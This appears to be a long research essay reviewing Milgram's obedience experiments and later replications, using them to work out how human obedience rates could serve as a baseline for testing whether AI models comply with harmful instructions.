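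Some participants were clearly suspicious at the time. Brannigan describes one who guessed that both slips in the draw said "teacher" and wrote to Milgram the next day. Others noticed that the learner's cheque looked worn from repeated use, or that his voice seemed to come from a loudspeaker. One secretly gave a weaker shock and heard the learner complain more. But another checked the death notices in the local newspaper because he was afraid he had killed the learner.

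Interviews recorded immediately after the sessions avoid hindsight. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 of them (Jarrett, 2017, *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*). When explaining why they had continued, 72% of the obedient participants said that the learner was not really being harmed. In the questionnaire, only 20% of obedient participants said that he was probably or certainly not getting shocks.

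The two figures are compatible, because a person could believe that the shocks were painful and also accept the experimenter's assurance that they did no damage. In the interviews, too, these participants had a reason to defend themselves, because they had just continued to the highest shock level and were explaining why.

### Experiments with real or openly unreal harm

Researchers have also studied the effect of belief by leaving participants in no doubt about what was happening to the victim. They have used an animal that really received shocks, a computer-generated person who obviously did not, and human volunteers who had agreed to mild shocks.

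In *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim* (1972), Charles Sheridan and Richard King told 26 students to give a puppy increasingly strong shocks whenever it made a mistake. The shocks were real, though weaker than the labels on the machine, and the students could see the puppy's distress. All 13 women and 7 of the 13 men continued to the end, an obedience rate of 77%.

This is strong evidence that people can obey at high rates without thinking that the victim is an actor. It does not show how many of Milgram's participants would have continued if they had been certain that the learner was really being shocked. People may be more willing to hurt an animal than a person, and the students could still have trusted the experimenter not to let the puppy suffer lasting injury. With only 26 participants, the 95% interval for the obedience rate runs from 58% to 89%.

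Mel Slater and colleagues tested the opposite situation in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006). Their learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew that she was not real. All 11 participants who communicated with her only by text gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 (74%) gave every shock and six stopped early, although nobody was suffering.

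People who saw and heard the virtual learner also had stronger physical signs of stress than those who used text, which supports Holland's finding that visible distress does not prove belief. The experiment's 74% is more relevant than Milgram's rate to an AI test that openly presents its victim as fictional. But it is not a corrected version of Milgram's rate, because we can't tell from the experiment what the same people would do to someone they thought was real.

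*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a method in which volunteers come in pairs and take turns giving and receiving real shocks on the back of the hand. They agree to this in front of each other, and Caspar adjusts the current until it is painful but bearable. The person giving the shocks sees the other's hand twitch on a screen. Several volunteers said they had suspected a hidden purpose until they could choose their role or felt the shocks themselves.

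In Caspar's earlier studies with similar methods, only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed. Twenty-one of them, fewer than 3% of all volunteers, did so to spare the other person. Of the other six, three did the opposite of whatever they were ordered to do, and three gave shocks when Caspar had told them not to.

Caspar then redesigned the task to get more disobedience. The experimenter gave orders through headphones from another room, and some volunteers were given no reason to obey. This time 108 of about 180 people said they had deliberately disobeyed. Volunteers who had heard a scientific reason for the task refused an average of 20% of the orders to give a shock, compared with 43% for those who had not.

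These results show that people who know the pain is real may still obey almost every time, and that the rate depends heavily on the set-up. But the results cannot replace Milgram's rates, because the shocks were mild, the other person had consented, and the orders did not escalate towards apparent danger. Caspar also counted refusals of separate orders, so a volunteer could refuse some and obey the rest, unlike in Milgram's procedure.

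### How much belief changes the baseline

Milgram's questionnaire allows a rough correction for participants' doubts about the shocks. The table below pools respondents from all conditions and recalculates the obedience rate using different minimum levels of belief for inclusion.

| Participants included | Obedient participants | Obedience rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 290 of 658 | 44.1% |
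| Everyone except those certain there were no shocks | 279 of 642 | 43.5% |
| Those who fully or probably believed | 214 of 527 | 40.6% |
| Those who fully believed | 139 of 369 | 37.7% |

One reason Russell gives for keeping uncertain participants is that they risked hurting the learner if they continued. The learner was behind a wall, so participants who suspected a trick usually could not be sure. One participant in the friend-or-relative condition said he did not believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter asked why he did not just continue, he replied, "I can’t take that chance."

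On this view, researchers should exclude only people who were certain the shocks were fake, which hardly changes the rate. This rule makes sense for measuring willingness to risk harming someone, but for measuring willingness to harm someone knowingly, only participants who fully believed the shocks were real are relevant. Researchers should apply the same rule to people and to models that appear to recognise a test.

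The rate for a single condition needs a further assumption, because the table combines very different set-ups. Suppose that o is the obedience rate in the condition, b is the share of obedient participants who believed, and d is the share of defiant participants who believed. The obedience rate among believers is then:

- corrected rate = (o × b) ÷ (o × b + (1 − o) × d)

For condition 5, o is 0.65. If b and d were the same there as in the whole questionnaire, at 0.479 and 0.625, the corrected rate would be 59%. That rate would be based on only about 21 believers out of 40 participants, so its 95% interval would run from roughly 38% to 77%.

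The corrected rate is sensitive to b. If obedient participants had believed the shocks were real as often as defiant ones did, and some later claimed doubts to excuse themselves, the corrected rate would return to 65%. If the 72% who told interviewers that the learner was not really being harmed had all thought the shocks were fake, b would be 0.28 and the rate would fall to 45%.

Nobody can now determine the correct value of b, because Milgram did not record what each participant believed at the moment of deciding, 122 people did not answer the question later, and researchers disagree about how much doubt should exclude someone. A paper that gives a corrected rate should therefore state how it decided who believed the shocks were real and show the uncorrected rate beside it.

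## Deciding what the obedient behaviour shows

Two groups can obey at the same rate for different reasons. If Milgram's participants continued because they wanted to help science, and a model continues because its developers trained it to follow instructions, the model could match their 65% obedience rate but behave differently once the instructions or the purpose of the study changed. To treat similar rates as a sign of similar causes, a researcher therefore has to decide why people obeyed, which psychologists still dispute.

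### The agentic state

In his 1974 book, Milgram explained the obedience as the result of an agentic state, in which a person "defines himself as an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" and no longer feels responsible for his actions. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, quote this definition and add that Milgram thought such people became so intent on the authority's wishes that they lost awareness of the consequences.

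Milgram was therefore claiming that obedient people feel less responsible and also stop attending to the victim. The evidence against the claim about attention is strong. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) describes participants who sweated, laughed and tried to argue their way out. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who pooled Milgram's conditions.) *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* (Dolan, 2016) reports that, in recordings of 117 participants, people who went to the end also resisted the experimenter or tried to. Some teachers pronounced the correct answer more loudly to help the learner, kept the shocks as short as they could, or begged the experimenter to check on him (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015, *Shock Treatment*). *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues,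 2018) looked for this kind of help in a virtual version of the experiment and concluded that the findings refuted the agentic state.

The learner's behaviour and identity also affected when people quit. Participants were most likely to quit when he protested most strongly, especially at 150 volts. Only 15% went to the end when he was a friend or relative, although the experimenter was still in the room giving orders. If obedient people had stopped attending to the learner, his identity should have made little difference.

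Haslam, Reicher and Millard add that the agentic state cannot explain why obedience varied so much between conditions, because the conditions that produced more obedience were not the ones that did more to make people hand over responsibility. But obedience did fall when the experimenter left the room, as Milgram's theory would predict if the agentic state depends on having an authority present.

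Milgram's claim about responsibility has more support. Jerry Burger, Zachary Girgis and Caroline Manning analysed what people said during and after a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram’s obedience studies*, reports that participants who expressed a sense of responsibility were the least likely to go past that point. Feeling responsible may have made them stop. But those who continued also had a motive to place the responsibility on someone else, and the experimenter made this easy by telling anyone who asked that he was responsible.

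People who voiced concern for the learner needed more prods, but were just as likely as others to give the 150-volt shock. A model's expressions of concern may be an equally poor guide to whether it will refuse, so a test should record concern and refusal separately.

### Engaged followership

Haslam and Reicher's alternative is engaged followership. They argue that the teacher was torn between an experimenter who wanted him to continue and a learner who wanted him to stop. He continued if he identified more with the experimenter, as a representative of science, than with the learner, as a fellow member of the public, and stopped if the reverse was true. Identifying with someone here means seeing yourself as part of the same group and sharing its aims. On this account, obedient participants knew they were causing harm but thought it was for a good cause.

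Milgram himself wondered in his unpublished notebooks whether "cooperation" might describe the behaviour better than "obedience", according to Haslam, Reicher and Birney's research review, *Questioning authority*.

Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith published a test of the idea in 2012. Milgram had never measured identification, so they asked other people to judge his conditions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, the judges were 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year psychology students who had not yet learned about Milgram's work. The judges heard a description of the baseline condition and details of 15 variants. They then rated how far each variant would lead participants to identify with the experimenter and the scientific community and, separately, with the learner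 and the general community.

The ratings predicted obedience well. Obedience rates were higher in conditions that scored higher for identification with the experimenter and lower in those that scored higher for identification with the learner. The experimenter's rating minus the learner's was also a very strong predictor.

The students' ratings are more useful, because the academics probably knew which conditions had produced the most obedience. But the students were still guessing, half a century later, how people in New Haven would have felt. They could also have got the pattern right because it is obvious that a teacher would be more reluctant to hurt a man in the same room than a man behind a wall. Most theories of obedience would lead us to expect this too.

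The study also compared conditions rather than people, so it cannot show that, within one condition, the participants who obeyed were the ones who identified with the experimenter. Reicher, Haslam and Smith acknowledged that their method was unorthodox and presented the results as a reason to run proper experiments.

Interviews with Milgram's participants give mixed support to the theory of engaged followership. Straight after their sessions, 11 of 46 obedient participants (24%) said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. Birney and colleagues cite this as evidence for the theory. The Psychologist, reporting on the same interviews, concluded that they provided little evidence for it, since most obedient participants said instead that nobody was being seriously harmed. The 24% may be too low, because it counts only people who raised the subject themselves.

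Participants also wrote to Milgram after learning the experiment's real purpose. One told him, "I am happy to have been of service." Haslam and Reicher treat such letters as some of the most compelling evidence for their theory. But Milgram had by then praised the participants for advancing science, so the letters may reflect what he told them more than what they thought while using the shock machine.

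Birney and colleagues also point to two of Milgram's conditions. Obedience was 48% in the Bridgeport office and 20% when the person giving instructions had no academic affiliation. Neither figure isolates the effect of science, because the lower obedience in Bridgeport may be due to chance and the 20% appears to come from the "peer authority" condition, which differed in other ways too.

### Which prods work

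Only the fourth of Milgram's prods, "You have no other choice, you must go on," is plainly an order, and participants nearly always refused when they heard it. One replied, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America." If people continued because they were following orders, clearer orders should have worked better.

Burger and his colleagues found the same pattern. In their sessions, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth.

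These percentages do not show that the wording made the difference, because the experimenter always used the prods in the same order, so anyone who heard the fourth had already resisted three. Suppose that 100 people hesitate, that 50 of them will never continue, and that each of the other 50 has a 90% chance of continuing after any prod. The first prod gets 45 of the 100 to continue. Only five of the remaining 55 can still be persuaded, so the second prod works on about 8% of those who hear it, and the third on about 1%. The prods would seem to get much weaker even if all of them were equally persuasive.

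Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, removed this problem by giving each person only one of the four prods. They recruited 100 people for an online study supposedly about neuroscience and assigned 25 to each prod. Participants had to describe the groups in 30 pictures, choosing one of five negative words, such as "cruel" or "lazy", for each. This was easy at first, because the pictures started with the Ku Klux Klan, but the groups became increasingly pleasant, ending with a family walking in a park. After each choice, the prod appeared above two buttons, one to continue and one to stop.

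Another 25 people sorted the prods beforehand into requests, appeals to science, orders and justifications. The table shows how many of them classed each prod as an order, and then the results from Burger's sessions and the online study.

| Prod | Classed as an order | Continued in Burger's sessions | Average picture reached online | Reached picture 30 | Finished the follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
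| Please continue | 4% | 64% | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 16% | 46% | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 36% | 10% | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 76% | 0% | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The appeal to the experiment did best on all three online measures. The order did worst on two of them, but on the third, 44% of people given the order reached the last picture, compared with 24% of those given the polite request. With 25 people per prod, that 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so it could easily be chance. The same is true of the 20-point gap between the order and the appeal, so the evidence that the order did worse than the appeal comes from the other two measures.

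The study by Haslam, Reicher and Birney supports the conclusion that people persist longer when someone gives them a reason connected with the research than when someone tells them they have no choice. Their broader conclusion that "people do not naturally obey orders" is too strong, since 11 of the 25 people who received only the order still went to the end.

It is also unclear whether the reason had to be about science. Across the four prods, the more often judges classed a prod as an appeal to science, the more often they classed it as a justification, so any good reason might have worked just as well.

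Answers to the follow-up questions did not differ significantly between prods, so they did not show that the successful prod had made people identify more with the research. Participants generally identified with psychological science and the study's aims, but not with the researchers. Haslam, Reicher and Birney reply that people can follow a scientist as a representative of science without identifying with him personally. Only 68 participants finished these questions, and the completion rate differed between prods, so the answers are weak evidence either way.

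### Direct tests of identification

Haslam, Reicher and Millard came closer to repeating Milgram's experiment by using professional actors as participants. A film director helped 14 actors develop characters based partly on their own lives. The actors knew that their characters had volunteered for a psychology experiment, but not what it involved. The researchers rebuilt Milgram's laboratory and shock machine and put seven actors through the condition in which the learner complains about his heart. The other seven took part in four different conditions.

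All 14 actors went to at least 195 volts, and their average maximum was 301 volts. Milgram's participants averaged 345 volts in the corresponding conditions. Ten of the actors heard the fourth prod, and nine of them stopped immediately. This matches the earlier results, but these ten had already heard the other prods.

After the session, each actor rated how much the character had identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and how much with the learner. The researchers subtracted the rating for the learner from the rating for the experimenter and found that actors with a larger difference gave stronger shocks, with a correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. With only 14 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.84.

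Most of the relationship came from identification with the learner, which had a correlation of −0.59 with the maximum shock: actors who identified with him more tended to stop earlier. Identification with the experimenter had a correlation of only 0.36, which was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that sympathy for the learner reduces obedience than that commitment to science increases it. Even the effect of sympathy is uncertain, because the actors gave their ratings after deciding whether to stop and may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

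Birney and colleagues tested commitment to science more directly by changing how scientific the study seemed. They reused the picture task, but told some participants that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science. People tend to see neuroscience as a "harder" and more typical science, so engaged followership implies that participants should persist longer when told they are helping neuroscience.

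In Study 1, which had 198 postgraduate students, participants in the neuroscience version described an average of 22.8 groups before stopping, compared with 18.1 in the social science version. Those in the neuroscience version also trusted scientists slightly more, but the researchers could not show that trust explained their longer persistence. In Study 2, with 396 people, participants again went further for neuroscience.

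Study 3, with 382 people, did not find the effect. Birney and colleagues suggest that the timing may explain this, because they collected the data in late 2020, when social science had become prominent in controlling COVID-19. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The task may also have left little room for a difference, since 63% of participants in Study 3 completed all 30 pictures, compared with 39% in Study 1. However, Study 2 found the effect even though 68% completed them.

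Study 4, with 306 people, found that participants who saw the research as more typical of science also considered it more worthwhile and trusted the researchers more, and that these attitudes in turn predicted persistence. Because the study did not compare two versions, it cannot show whether the attitudes came before the persistence or after it. Someone who has just completed 30 unpleasant tasks has a reason to decide that they were worth doing.

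The online task differs greatly from Milgram's experiment. Participants could leave with one click, and nobody suffered in front of them. Haslam, Reicher and Birney acknowledged that it lacked the drama of the original and had no equivalent of the learner urging participants to stop. Its results can suggest what motivates people to persist with an unpleasant task, but not how much those motives mattered to Milgram's participants, who heard a man screaming in the next room.

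Experiments with real shocks have given engaged followership less support. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar (2026) ordered volunteers to give mildly painful shocks to another person. They divided the volunteers into those who identified more and less with the experimenter, and found no difference in how often the two groups refused in order to spare the victim. Le and Caspar list several earlier studies with real shocks that also failed to confirm the link between identification and obedience. In one, identification correlated with obedience but no longer predicted it once the researchers accounted for other factors.

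Le and Caspar suggest that the students and actors in the supporting studies may have been too similar, which could have inflated the correlations. Their own study is also limited, because splitting people into two groups discards information about how much each person identified, and because the shocks were again mild and given to a consenting volunteer.

To find out how identification might work, they also measured the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling an action and its result. People who feel in control tend to perceive less time between the action and the result. On Milgram's account, identifying with the experimenter might weaken this sense by making it easier to hand over control, but on Haslam and Reicher's account it might strengthen it, because people would treat the experimenter's goals as their own.

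Volunteers who identified less with the experimenter showed a stronger sense of agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. Those who identified more did not show this difference. Perhaps they experienced obeying as their own choice, which would fit engaged followership. But identifying more did not make them more obedient, so it is still unclear how identification would produce obedience.

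Evidence about the victim is more consistent. Le and Caspar describe a 2023 experiment by Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Dolinski, who used a version of Milgram's procedure that ended at 150 volts. Participants obeyed less when Grzyb and Dolinski led them to believe that the learner's values were very similar to their own.

### The sessions as arguments

Stephen Gibson instead studied what the experimenter and the teacher said to each other. The experimenter's unscripted remarks included reassurances for people who were wavering, and Haslam, Reicher and Birney's review lists these among the unreported factors that were critical to the results.

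Gibson also found a tactic that Milgram's published accounts had left out. In some sessions of the voice-feedback condition, the experimenter left the room, apparently to ask the learner whether he would go on, and came back and said they could continue. A teacher who heard this had a much better reason to carry on than one who heard only "Please continue."

If the outcome depended on who won the argument, a condition's obedience rate partly measures how persuasive the experimenter was. Two teachers in the same condition may also have faced quite different pressure. An AI test that uses only the four printed prods is more standardised than Milgram's experiment, but it leaves out some of the persuasion behind the human obedience rate.

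Authority could still have had an effect even though the fourth prod failed. Gibson (2019), in *Obedience without orders*, argues that psychologists should widen their idea of obedience so that it does not require direct orders. The teacher knew what the experimenter wanted because the procedure was built around it. He could therefore submit to the experimenter's authority without being given an order, as many employees do when they carry out a routine.

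### Broken rules and the experimenter's silence

Kaposi and Sumeghy's 2026 study casts doubt on the idea that obedient participants were committed to the science. They listened to 136 recordings from four conditions close to the baseline and checked whether participants followed all five steps of the shock cycle. Petrova reports that none of the fully obedient participants did so throughout the session. On average, obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while disobedient participants broke them in 30.6% of those they completed before quitting.

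The participants had learned the procedure properly. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins explains that they practised the full cycle seven times and had printed instructions on the desk. The experimenter also told them that it was very important to follow the procedure exactly.

Some violations were omissions, such as failing to announce the voltage, while others made the memory test pointless. The most frequent violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was still shouting, so he could not hear it and was bound to get another shock. Obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences with protests, and disobedient participants in 9.4%.

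Violations were rare early on, increased sharply once the learner began to protest, and stayed frequent after he fell silent. Disobedient participants missed some or all of the later stages, so their average of 30.6% might have been lower than the obedient participants' 48.4% even if both groups had behaved the same way until the disobedient participants quit. This problem affects the figures for reading over protests less, because Robbins reports that obedient participants read over them more often at every point where the learner protested.

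Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the sessions had stopped being a legitimate scientific exercise. The experimenter rarely corrected the violations. By staying silent as the memory test broke down, he let participants see that only the shocks mattered. The researchers compare this to coercive control, a term from domestic violence research for domination that doesn't require explicit threats. They doubt that people in this position were free enough for their behaviour to count as willing obedience.

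Kaposi develops this argument in *‘Please continue’*, where he writes that participants quit as soon as the experimenter seemed rude, but were extremely vulnerable to his smallest remarks. ISRF's *Milgram and Beyond*, a description of Kaposi's wider project, attributes the experimenter's power to his disengagement from participants as moral beings rather than to explicit instructions. This would explain why a direct order failed while a mild "Please continue" often worked, although the fixed sequence of the prods could also explain it.

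The recordings show what people said and did, but not why. Participants may have skipped steps because they were anxious, forgot them, or wanted to finish quickly. Someone who talked over the screams may have been trying not to hear them. Participants could have had any of these motives and still have believed in the research at the start, so the violations do not disprove engaged followership. But they do make it harder to believe that people went to 450 volts out of concern for a memory experiment that they were no longer carrying out properly.

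The experimenter's silence is also open to interpretation. He may have ignored mistakes because his script had no prods for them. To show that his silence increased obedience, researchers would have to compare these sessions with ones in which he corrected the mistakes.

### What an AI test would need to vary

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists four typical ingredients of obedience: a legitimate authority, a demand that the person sees as immoral, a feeling of conflict, and a decision to comply. It distinguishes obedience from compliance in general, which includes any favourable response to a request. If a model would give the shocks without being asked, or treats the scene as harmless fiction, its compliance lacks some of these ingredients and is not comparable with human obedience.

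When the ingredients are present, the researcher can test each explanation by changing only the feature that is important to that explanation.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes one further explanation in the table, which is that people tend to continue an activity once they have started it. The small steps on Milgram's shock machine would have encouraged this.

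| Explanation | What to change in the AI test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | Whether the experimenter accepts responsibility or tells the model that it is responsible | Less obedience when the model is responsible |
| Engaged followership: the project | Whether the shocks serve valuable research or a trivial purpose | More obedience for valuable research |
| Engaged followership: the learner | Whether the learner shares the values that the model expresses | Less obedience when he does |
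| Reasons work better than orders | Which prod the model receives, with only one type in each run | More obedience after a reason than after an order |
| Persuasion | Whether the experimenter can answer objections freely or only repeat a script | More obedience when he can answer freely |
| Coercion through silence | Whether the experimenter corrects skipped steps or ignores them | More obedience when he ignores them |
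| Momentum | Whether the shocks increase gradually or start near the top | More obedience when they increase gradually |

A researcher needs to check that each change worked. Birney and colleagues asked participants how "hard" they considered the science, and the neuroscience version scored higher. A researcher can ask a model, in separate runs, how valuable each project is. If it rates both equally, the same obedience rate in both versions is not evidence for or against engaged followership.

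Milgram's four prods need two additions. One is a prod that gives a reason unrelated to research, such as a promise to finish the session, which would show whether appeals to science have any special force. The other is a version with no prod, which would show whether prods have any effect.

In the responsibility test, the model's behaviour is better evidence than its explanation of that behaviour. A model can write "I am only following instructions" because many people in its training data wrote similar things, even if this had no bearing on its decision. If the model is just as obedient when the experimenter tells it that it is responsible, the agentic state is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

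Testing the coercion account requires the full five-step task, so that the model has steps it could skip. The researcher should count skipped steps separately before and after the learner starts protesting. A model that skips steps at a constant rate may just be bad at long tasks. If it skips more steps once the protests begin, the result would be closer to what Kaposi and Sumeghy found, though it would not show that the model was under stress.

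These comparisons also need more runs than the human studies had participants. The margin of error on a difference can reach 28 percentage points with 25 runs of each version, but is at most about 7 points with 400 runs of each. If no human experiment has made the same change, the researcher needs to run both versions with people under matching conditions.

Suppose that a model goes to 450 volts in 65% of runs with Milgram's full sequence of prods, the same rate as people in the coronary condition. The rate rises to 90% with only the direct order and falls to 30% with only the appeal to the experiment. People in Haslam, Reicher and Birney's online study persisted longer after the appeal than after the order. The model would match the human baseline with the full sequence, but its opposite response to the two prods would suggest that it was obeying for a different reason.

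## Using later replications to update the obedience figure

Milgram ran his sessions more than sixty years ago, so a researcher may want a more recent human baseline. Ethics rules now prevent psychologists from repeating the full procedure, so several teams have run partial replications that stop at 150 volts, the tenth of the 30 switches. Their obedience rates range from 63% to 90%, but "obedience" in these studies does not mean going to 450 volts, as it did in Milgram's.

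### The decision at 150 volts

In Milgram's conditions with spoken protests, the learner first demands to be released after the 150-volt shock. Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) combined data from eight conditions and found that 36.9% of the participants who refused to continue stopped at 150 volts. The next most common stopping point was 315 volts, with 10.6%.

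Stopping at 150 volts means that the participant pressed the 150-volt switch, heard the learner's demand and would not press the next one.

Packer found that conditions with lower obedience rates had more refusals at 150 volts, and found no such pattern at any other voltage level. The learner's growing expressions of pain were not linked to refusal. Packer concluded that people who refused thought the learner's right to end the experiment outweighed the experimenter's orders.

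This is an inference from when people stopped, not from what they said. *Alive and well after all these years* (Burger, 2011) describes a similar idea from an earlier paper by Gilbert. The small increases in shock level gave participants no obvious place to stop, but the learner's first demand to be released changed what the experimenter was asking of them, so they could see the next shock as a different kind of act and refuse to give it. On either account, people who continued after the demand had already made the main decision, and later shocks gave them less reason to reconsider.

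Milgram's results in condition 5, where the learner also complains about his heart, fit this idea. Seven of the 40 men had stopped by 150 volts. Of the 33 who went on, 26 (79%) continued to 450 volts.

The 150-volt switch has special importance only if the learner has asked to stop. In condition 1 he had not, and all 40 men went past it. An AI test therefore needs to include the learner's spoken demand to stop at 150 volts if its result is to be compared with replications that depend on that demand.

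### Burger's partial replication

Jerry Burger used the 79% figure to design a version of condition 5 that an ethics board would accept. He planned to end each session once it was clear whether the participant would go on after the learner's demand. This would spare people the most stressful part of the procedure and still let him estimate how many would have finished.

Burger ran the experiment in 2006, with 70 adults, and published it in 2009. He made several changes to protect them:

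- **Screening:** He excluded volunteers who knew about Milgram's experiments. Through questions about stress and personal interviews, he also excluded people who might react badly. More than half of the original volunteers did not get through.
- **Right to leave:** He told participants repeatedly that they could stop at any time and keep their $50.
- **Sample shock:** He gave them 15 volts instead of Milgram's 45.
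- **Debriefing:** He told them that the shocks were fake as soon as the session ended.

He kept the 30-switch machine in full view, and his experimenter used Milgram's four prods.

In the main version, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were willing to go on after the learner's demand, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's condition 5. The 12.5-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it may be due to chance. Men and women did not differ in how often they obeyed.

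The other 30 participants first saw an actor, posing as a fellow participant, quietly refuse to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the real participant to take over. Nineteen of the 30 (63%) continued after the demand at 150 volts, which was not significantly lower than the rate in the main version.

That result seems to conflict with Milgram's condition with two defiant peers (number 7 in his archive notes, Experiment 17 in his 1974 book), where only 10% of participants fully obeyed. But *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram”* (Miller, 2009) points out that Burger used one refusing peer instead of two, made the refusal less dramatic, and placed it before the participant had given any shocks. Milgram also counted how many people reached 450 volts, while Burger counted how many went past 150. Burger's groups of 40 and 30 were also small enough that a fall of more than 20 percentage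 points could have gone undetected. His result therefore does not show that refusing peers have no effect.

Burger's 63% is a closer baseline than Milgram's 10% for an AI test in which one agent politely declines before the model starts, provided the researcher counts how often the model continues past 150 volts. If two agents work alongside the model and then quit, Milgram's condition is closer.

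### Projecting from 150 to 450 volts

To estimate how many of his participants would have finished, we can multiply Burger's 70% by the share of Milgram's men who finished after passing 150 volts:

- projected obedience rate = 28/40 × 26/33 = 0.70 × 0.79 = 55%

This projection is the closest thing to a modern version of Milgram's 65%, but nobody in Burger's study went to 450 volts. Both fractions used to calculate it also come from small groups. Allowing for chance in both gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 70%, which includes the original 65%, so the projection is not evidence that people have become less obedient.

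The interval does not include the larger uncertainty about whether the 79% still applies. Using that figure means assuming that the people who passed 150 volts in 2006 would have responded to the later screams, heart complaints and silence just as Milgram's men did, and that the screening and the reminders about leaving would not have changed how many quit after 150 volts.

The second assumption is doubtful. In Milgram's condition 5, seven men stopped by 150 volts and seven stopped later. In Burger's main version, 12 people stopped by 150 volts. The reminders may have led some people who would have quit later to quit at 150 volts instead. If so, Burger's remaining 28 would have included fewer reluctant people, and more than 79% of them would have finished.

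The table shows how the projection changes with the share of people assumed to finish. The condition 2 figures are 34 people at 150 volts, from Quartz's *researchers have replicated a notorious social experiment*, and 25 who finished, from Milgram's data sheets.

| Assumption about Burger's 28 continuing participants | Share who finish | Projected obedience rate |
|---|---|---|
| They would have behaved like Milgram's men in condition 5 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 55% |
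| They would have behaved like Milgram's men in condition 2 | 25 of 34 (74%) | 51% |
| Five of the people who would have quit later had already quit by 150 volts | 26 of 28 (93%) | 65% |

The projection could also be too high. Repeated reminders might have made people more willing to leave when the learner fell silent. If only 60% of the 28 had finished as a result, the rate would have been 42%.

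A researcher should not apply the 79% to a model. It describes what Milgram's participants did after they continued at 150 volts, and a model that continues at that point may be much more or less likely to continue at 300. The researcher can instead run the procedure to 450 volts with the model and count how often it continues to the end.

### What Miller and Elms objected to

Miller found the 150-volt method a convincing way to predict who would finish, and thought it could revive research on obedience. But he objected to Burger's direct comparison with Milgram, calling it "ill advised and unnecessary".

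Milgram's two main findings were that many people obeyed and that many of them were severely distressed as they did so. Burger designed his study to avoid strong emotional reactions and did not report how his participants reacted emotionally. Miller suspected that Burger's participants had felt too little moral conflict to look for a way out, which might explain why the refusing peer made no clear difference. People may give the early shocks quite willingly and the later ones against their own wishes. If so, a study that stops at 150 volts measures a different kind of obedience from the one Milgram measured.

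Burger's later analysis of what participants said gives this objection some support. Two-thirds of those who stopped early made at least one comment suggesting they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12% of those who continued. The people who clearly felt a conflict were mostly the ones who stopped. The analysis counts only spontaneous remarks, though, so participants who continued may have felt responsible without saying so.

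Miller also noticed that Burger's participants heard repeatedly that they could leave, but those who kept resisting heard the opposite in the fourth prod. Milgram had not given his participants the same explicit reminders, so Burger's 70% comes from people who had clearer permission to stop.

Alan Elms, Milgram's research assistant in the summer of 1961, thought that three other changes had raised the obedience rate in Burger's replication (Elms, 2009, *Obedience Lite*). Burger excluded people who had heard of Milgram's experiments, and they might have learned to question authority. He also excluded people who seemed likely to find the session upsetting, some of whom would probably have refused. And the 15-volt sample shock was only a slight tickle, so participants may have concluded that the machine was not very dangerous.

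The third reason is plausible because the 45-volt shock helped make Milgram's machine convincing. The second is less certain. Miller notes that strong emotional reactions did not predict disobedience in Milgram's sessions. Removing people who are easily upset would not necessarily remove those most likely to refuse.

The first exclusion makes sense for a comparison with Milgram's participants, who could not have known about his results. It is a problem for estimating how the general public would behave today, because people who know about the results are an important part of the public. A language model whose training data describes the experiment resembles the people Burger turned away, so his sample is an imperfect match for it.

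Elms also stressed that 63% of the refusers in Packer's analysis had stopped at a point other than 150 volts. Half of the men who defied the experimenter in condition 5 quit after 150 volts, and Burger could not observe anyone who would have done so. Elms had watched about 100 of the original sessions with Milgram, and the two competed to predict who would obey. They learned to recognise points after which a particular person was likely to continue to the end, but their predictions were never fully accurate.

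In his 2011 article, Burger defended the method by citing the 79% again. He argued that people's response to the first demand strongly indicated what they would do next, so it allowed reasonable estimates. That is a fair defence of the 55% as a rough projection, but it does not address the objection that Milgram's 79% came from people who had not been screened or repeatedly reminded that they could leave.

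Elms and Miller saw more value in using the 150-volt procedure to compare situations. If two groups go through the same screening and hear the same reminders, a difference in their obedience rates can show what changes obedience, even if neither rate is a good estimate for the public.

### The Polish replications

A group of psychologists in Poland has used the shortened procedure several times. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) tested 40 men and 40 women, and 90% pressed the tenth switch. Jacobs reports in *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders* that the participants were aged 18 to 69 and lived in a university town, and that none had taken a psychology course. They knew they could stop and still be paid. When the experimenter asked at the end whether the shocks hurt, they all said yes.

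The team also varied whether the learner was a man or a woman. Live Science's *Infamous 1960s Study Repeated* reports that three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman. Only eight people refused in total, so the split was six to two, which is too few to show a real difference.

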